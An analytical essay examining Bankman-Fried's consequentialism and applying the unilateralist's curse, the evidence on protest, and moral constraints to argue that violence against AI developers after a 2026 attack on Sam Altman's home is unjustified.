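By 2024 MacAskill doubted that Bankman-Fried had carefully calculated that fraud would do the most good. He noted that Bankman-Fried had commented approvingly on an article about moral constraints. He also drew on *Why They Do It*, Eugene Soltes's study of white-collar criminals, many of whom had been successful and admired. Soltes found that they seldom weighed costs against benefits and often didn't think of what they were doing as fraud. MacAskill concluded that oversight and incentives matter more than spotting people of bad character.

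Some of the evidence fits this account badly, because Bankman-Fried's fellow defendants said they had known that using the deposits was wrong. But a person can know that an act is wrong and still do it in a panic, without any theory about the greater good.

Bankman-Fried's statements about ethics are hard to interpret. Before FTX collapsed, he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that there must be "some line" a business shouldn't cross for the greater good, partly because a harmful business drives away partners. Afterwards Piper asked him whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and he replied, "Yeah. I mean that's not *all* of it but it's a lot". Many people took this as a confession that he had never believed in effective altruism. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Eden Lin argued that the exchange was only about his earlier claim that one shouldn't do unethical things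 for the greater good. On that reading, he could have believed in the movement's goals and been insincere only about this limit on how to pursue them.

A 2012 online post by Bankman-Fried gives some support to Lin's reading. He wrote that stealing money to put it to better use would be a mistake because it could lead to prison and other bad consequences. He agreed that following rules was usually wise, but held that one should "in the end" be an act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by its own consequences. So even as a student he knew about the costs that the simple calculation omits. He seems to have treated the rule against theft as a summary of those costs, which he could recalculate if circumstances changed. However, the post is weak evidence of his thinking ten years later.

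Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk is better documented. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said that, with a small caveat, he would play and keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. He reasoned about money in a similar way, because he thought a philanthropist's next million does about as much good as the last. That is doubtful for someone who supplies a large share of a small field's funding, since the best projects get their money first. Even if the fraud was not a utilitarian plan, he had publicly defended the kind of gambling that made it so costly.

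### Whether a consequentialist can mean it

Critics of MacAskill's statement doubted that a movement with utilitarian roots could reject "ends justify the means" unconditionally. A sophisticated consequentialist refuses to commit fraud because it almost always ends badly, but might accept it in a case where it wouldn't. Daily Nous's post doubted that MacAskill accepted a simple rule against harm, because any moral philosopher can quickly think of counterexamples. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, made the related point that it can be problematic to tell people to decide mainly by rules while denying that rules help make acts right. If a fraud turns out well, an act-consequentialist may have to say that it was the right act even though the person should never have chosen it.

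In a 2017 article on harmful careers, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd argued that taking a seriously harmful job in order to do good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases. Their standard example was a banker who commits fraud. But they allowed for exceptions, writing that most people would agree it was right to kill one person if that were the only way to save 100,000. With a world population of eight billion, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 80,000 saves 100,000 lives in expectation. Someone who treats expected lives like certain ones will therefore find many exceptions when considering actions that could reduce extinction risk.

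Defenders can reply that almost everyone accepts some such exception, including most philosophers who believe in constraints. The 2017 example also stipulates that the killing will work and that nothing else will. Real people never know that, and a speculative reduction in risk that would save 100,000 lives in expectation is a guess. This reply seems right, but it makes the norm depend on people recognising how little they know, which naive consequentialists fail to do.

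Some critics argued that the disavowals were worthless as evidence of sincerity, because after a scandal a consequentialist who secretly approved of useful fraud would condemn it in public, just as a sincere opponent would. That reasoning is sound for statements made after the collapse, but Yudkowsky, MacAskill and Todd, Ord and Karnofsky had all published their warnings before it. When one critic suggested that Chappell might be lying to protect the movement, Chappell replied that he had made the same argument in his doctoral dissertation a decade earlier. The early texts don't prove sincerity, since a movement always has a reputation to protect, but they make it unlikely that the disavowals were hurriedly invented after the collapse.

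Eric Schliesser, a philosopher in Amsterdam, argued that when utilitarian projects go badly, utilitarians blame misguided practitioners or the wrong kind of utilitarianism, and never ask whether the theory itself tends to go wrong in practice. By utilitarianism's own standards they should ask, since the effects of spreading a theory are consequences too. Defenders usually reply that people abuse every moral doctrine, as crusaders abused religion, which is true but doesn't show that all doctrines are equally easy to abuse. Karnofsky had already accepted the principle behind this criticism when he wrote that spreading a goal widely could be bad for the goal.

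### What stating a norm achieves

Bankman-Fried had heard the norm, understood the reasons for it and repeated it to a journalist, but he still broke it. A person who follows a rule only because it usually leads to better results can reconsider it whenever following it requires a sacrifice, and under pressure they will judge badly.

A public norm can still influence people other than the wrongdoer. It gives colleagues a reason to object and friends a reason to withdraw their support, and it makes it harder for the wrongdoer to expect gratitude afterwards. This works only if people act on what they see. Several of Bankman-Fried's early colleagues left Alameda in 2018, at least partly over concerns about his business ethics, yet the effective altruism movement went on to celebrate him as a model donor. MacAskill's emphasis on oversight responds to this kind of failure, although some effective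 altruists replied that boards and audits should be combined with closer attention to leaders' character. Both remedies depend on an organisation whose members can check one another. Someone who plans a drastic act alone has no board or auditor, and may hide the plan from people close to them.

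## Applying the two ideas to violence against AI development

Two long essays followed the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). Both reject violence, and neither mentions the unilateralist's curse. Toby Ord did use the curse to warn against irreversible lone action, but his examples were geoengineering and the smallpox genome. Applied to violence over AI, the argument would run roughly like this:

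- Many people could attack AI development without anyone's permission.
- Each of them has to estimate whether an attack would lower or raise the risk of extinction, and their estimates vary.
- Most people who share the fear of extinction think violence would do harm.
- Nobody can undo an attack.
- So anyone who finds themselves in favour of one has probably overestimated its value and should hold back.

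Suppose an attack is equally likely to help or harm, and each person judges correctly 70% of the time. Someone who favours the attack but learns that ten others independently judged it harmful should put the chance that it would help at about one in 2,000. They can reach this conclusion without changing their mind about how dangerous AI is.

### Testing the premises

Many people could attack AI development. If 10,000 people fear extinction from AI, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly deciding that an attack would help and carrying it out, the chance of at least one attack is 63%. With 100,000 people, it is over 99.99%. A single attack is therefore very weak evidence of what everyone else believes.

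Violence also differs from the geoengineering case because one country could produce the whole effect of geoengineering alone, while no individual can halt a worldwide industry. One attacker can still discredit a whole movement, though. Bostrom and colleagues extended the curse to cases where any one person can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. A peaceful movement is an example, since it stays peaceful only if every member does.

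The assumption that people judge independently is much weaker. Many people who worry about AI read the same few writers, who oppose violence. If the ten opponents in the example all took their view from one essay, their views would count as one and cancel out the view of the person in favour, so the chance that the attack would help would go back to 50%. If they drew on two independent sources, it would be 30%. The community may also share an exaggerated fear of AI, but in that case the argument for violence is weaker, because there is less risk for an attack to reduce.

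Public condemnation may overstate private opposition to violence. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* pointed out that supporters of terrorism are unlikely to come forward and argue. Asking a wider group doesn't fully solve the problem either. Mowshowitz noted that Instagram users had cheered the attack for reasons unrelated to extinction, and that large parts of the public no longer firmly oppose political violence in polls.

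The simplest of Bostrom and colleagues' rules, deferring to existing law, avoids this problem because nobody has to guess what others think. Arson and murder are crimes everywhere, so the rule doesn't leave the decision to the most permissive country, as it can with geoengineering.

The curse also applies only to people who want what is best for everyone. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The *Wall Street Journal* described a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened employees' children as "punishment" for a supposed theft. Neither case suggests that the person was weighing humanity's survival. Mowshowitz predicted that over the next several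 years, most concern about AI-related violence would have nothing to do with extinction.

Someone who is certain of doom may give other people's opinions no weight, and can still be wrong about what would prevent it. If extinction were inevitable whatever anyone did, violence would save nobody. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 99% must have some idea of how it might be avoided in the other 1% of cases. If most of those cases depend on an international agreement, an attack that makes agreement a tenth less likely removes nearly a tenth of the remaining chance of survival. *Rejecting Violence* warns that even a rise in risk from 98% to 99% would be catastrophic, since it would halve the chance of survival.

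A person can also be overconfident that an attack would help. On the same assumptions as before, someone 99.9% sure of this would need to hear nine independent contrary opinions before their confidence fell below 50%. If they dismiss every opponent as a coward, their confidence won't fall, because they won't count any of those opinions as evidence.

An attack is irreversible, which is a reason to wait. But extinction is irreversible too, and someone who expects superintelligence within a year may think waiting is the greater gamble. Irreversibility is therefore a weak argument against an attack unless there is also reason to doubt that the attack would work.

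The warning against naive consequentialism still applies to a person who ignores everyone else, because it concerns their own reasoning. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the technology investor Garry Tan quoted a college memoir in which Daniel Moreno-Gama, the suspect in the Altman case, called himself a consequentialist. Tan also quoted a January 2026 post in which Moreno-Gama wrote, "We must deal with the threat first and ask questions later." If the quotations are accurate, his approach was the opposite of allowing for error. The results were also poor, since the alleged attack led to serious criminal charges and AI development continued.

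### Other routes to the same conclusion

Yudkowsky rejected violence because of how the AI industry works. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so if one company disappeared, others would buy the chips it would have used. A company would soon replace a chief executive who became too frightened to continue. No researcher holds a unique secret, and if one failed to make a discovery, someone else would make it a few months later.

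Most activism can succeed in part. Blocking one coal plant, for example, leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air. Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence is different because stopping 5% of AI research would only postpone everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of humanity. He compared acting out of desperation to killing puppies to cure a child's terminal cancer, which would not work however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

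His argument is less decisive about delay. Extra time has some value if governments might agree on a treaty or researchers might learn to control superintelligence. One commenter suggested that an attacker might also hope to frighten others out of the industry. Whether an attack would help on balance depends on how long it would delay development and how far it would set back diplomacy, and nobody has measured either. A week's delay, for example, would not be worth setting diplomacy back by years.

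*Rejecting Violence* argues that the side effects of violence would be much larger than any delay it caused. Governments would treat AI safety as a security threat and make decisions in secret. China, which tolerates no violence by private groups, would stop talking to anyone associated with the attacks. Frightened executives would speed up development, companies would cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits, and cautious researchers would avoid the field.

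These are predictions, and they all support the same conclusion. The author admitted in the comments that he or she left out the best case for violence for fear that someone would quote it out of context. A commenter doubted that a violent faction would discredit everyone else, arguing that radical green groups have had little effect on mainstream climate activism.

The aftermath of the April attack gives some support to the prediction of stigma. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, but they still faced questions about it (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

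*Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, a LessWrong discussion, contains the argument closest to the curse. One reply says that people who think their case is an exception to the taboo are "nearly always wrong", and nearly always make things worse. On this argument, as with the curse, believing that you have found an exception is evidence that you are mistaken. But the reply's argument is based on the record of people who believed the same thing in the past, so it applies even when nobody else could act.

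Mowshowitz called violence immoral, illegal and ineffective, and said it would be immoral even if it were effective. That last claim is a moral constraint, so it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

### What the evidence on protest shows

Yudkowsky wrote that, according to statistics, nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, versus 26% of the violent ones.

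Those campaigns were mass movements trying to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. A lone attacker who wants an industry regulated is acting on a much smaller scale and has a narrower goal. Movements also choose their tactics, and if they tend to take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless, violence will look less effective than it is.

Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning what people read. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined the results of laboratory studies in which participants read news articles about real or invented protests and then rated their support for the protesters' cause. They measured effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average ratings in standard deviations. Nonviolent protest raised support by *d* = 0.25, a small but clear effect. The effect of violent protest was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19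 to 0.12, so it may slightly lower support, slightly raise it or make no difference.

Sympathy after reading an article is very different from a change in policy. A critic in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay added that successful violent groups frighten people into not calling them violent, and that journals may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. Another commenter, who had reviewed the research, was 90% confident that peaceful protest probably works, 80% confident that violent protest probably doesn't, and only 40% confident that violent protest backfires.

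So there is better evidence that violence against AI development would not work than that it would make things worse. The first claim is enough to show that an attack would take more lives than it saved, because an attack that leaves the risk of extinction unchanged still kills its victims.

### Whether the belief leads to violence

Tan called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology that predicts extinction. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* likewise accuses the movement of setting "no logical ceiling on justified action".

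Some of Tan's evidence is disputed. He described the suspect as a PauseAI member with six community roles. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages on its forum in two years, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". On Discord, a "role" can be just a label on an account, which may explain the difference. Tan also alleged that moderators had deleted another member's warning about violent rhetoric, which would be a serious failure if true.

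An attack by someone in a large, frightened group is predictable in the sense that the 63% figure illustrates, but it isn't a logical consequence of the group's belief. Many vegans think factory farming is an atrocity, and few conclude that they should attack farmers. Yudkowsky gave the example of people in 1945 who expected nuclear weapons to spread until someone used them. They worked for controls on the weapons and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity.

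Violence against technology is also decades old (Lubrano, 2026, *A Silent Escalation*), so it can occur without a theory of superintelligence. Combs (2026) reported in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that another cause is desperation, which can come from talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive. Much of that talk comes from the industry's own supporters.

Tan's argument about language is stronger. Stop AI has described OpenAI's work as "attempted murder", and a reader who takes that literally may think of violence as self-defence. Mowshowitz asked people worried about AI to stop calling developers murderers or saying that the companies had brought attacks on themselves, but he still thought they should state the danger plainly. "This technology will probably kill everyone" is a prediction, and how some listeners react to it doesn't affect whether it is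 true.

### If violence could work, or the law failed

Tan also recounted that a journalist once asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking data centres himself. Yudkowsky responded by asking whether the journalist would conclude that AI had stopped after seeing a headline that he had done so. Tan concluded that Yudkowsky's restraint was "strategic, not moral".

This is a doubtful description of Yudkowsky, since he had already argued in a 2008 essay against murder even when it seems to benefit the tribe. Mowshowitz replied more generally that people stress ineffectiveness because it is less obvious, while almost everyone already agrees violence is immoral.

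The criticism does identify a weakness in the argument, though. A person who refrains *only* because violence wouldn't work might change their mind if they heard a plan that seemed likely to work. The curse and the warning against naive consequentialism are both reasons to distrust one's judgment that a plan would work. A moral constraint is stronger, since it applies even if the plan would work.

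Another objection is that the law may fail, perhaps because technology companies have too much influence over politicians. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I. In the commenter's view, Parliament's use of force was legitimate because the king was violating established norms, not because it was part of the state.

Even if that is right, Parliament was an assembly that had to win wide support, which helped protect it against the curse. A lone attacker has no such protection. Opponents of AI still have peaceful options, and campaigns against data centres have already stopped or delayed billions of dollars' worth of projects. If those options ran out, the situation would be more desperate, but an attack would still not stop companies in other countries.

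### Companies that build risky AI alone

The curse applies to AI companies too. Each decides for itself whether building a more powerful system would be good for the world, and if the most optimistic company goes ahead, everyone bears the risk. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that expects its rivals to build the system anyway may think that its contribution to the danger is small. The curse doesn't describe the companies' situation perfectly, because they also want profit, and it does harm only if the system is a bad idea. People who expect great benefits from AI can also object that giving every critic a veto would block good projects.

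None of this supports lone resistance. Someone who attacks a company because it acted on its own judgment is also acting on their own judgment, with less information about what the company is building and no legal authority. The remedy Bostrom and colleagues proposed is a shared decision, like the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research. Rules in one country are not enough if the work can move abroad, so the argument leads towards a binding international agreement.

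Yudkowsky reached the same policy through a different argument. Under his proposed treaty, countries would gather the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He accepted that this would require force, but distinguished force that people can predict and avoid by obeying a known rule from violence that could come from anyone. As a precedent, he pointed to governments slowing the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship.

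He explained the line about airstrikes in his 2023 *TIME* article the same way, saying he had spelled out the threat because countries sometimes start wars by misreading vague warnings. He complained that critics who accused him of calling for "bombing datacenters" had invented the quotation.

It is unclear whether such a strike would be lawful. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the article on the EA Forum, knew of no treaty that permits force against a country that hasn't signed it, unless that country attacks first. In the commenter's view, Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which came up as a precedent, was unlawful. This is a gap in the proposal, because a treaty that binds only its signatories leaves the decision about AI development to any country that stays outside it. Governments usually close such gaps through negotiation and pressure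 on each other, which private citizens cannot replace with force.

### Leaks and hunger strikes

Taken alone, the curse would also discourage much milder acts. Any one of hundreds of employees might be able to leak a document. Bostrom and colleagues noted that someone is more likely to publish sensitive information as the number of journalists with access to it grows. A hunger striker can likewise go ahead even if every ally thinks the strike is a mistake. If the curse were the only objection to violence, these acts would seem wrong for the same reason.

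Violence, hunger strikes and leaks differ in who gets hurt and who decides afterwards. An attacker injures people who never agreed to the risk, while hunger strikers mainly endanger themselves and can stop if someone persuades them to. Leaking evidence, such as hidden test results, can harm people, but it can also bring the public and the courts into the decision by letting them judge for themselves. This makes Daniel Ellsberg's leak easier to defend. Leaking a powerful model's weights doesn't have that defence, because it gives everyone the system itself.

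A commenter on *Rejecting Violence* asked whether a hunger strike is "borderline" violent, since a death would place an enormous burden of guilt on AI developers. A hunger strike can put pressure on developers, but they remain physically safe and free to refuse, unlike people under attack.

For these milder acts, the curse is a reason to consult others first. Someone considering a leak can ask a lawyer whether the law protects the disclosure, and a journalist whether the document shows what it seems to show. Someone considering a hunger strike can ask allies and a doctor. If most of them advise against the act, that is evidence, though not proof, that it would be a mistake. Someone planning an attack can hardly ask for such advice, because anyone they consult may call the police.
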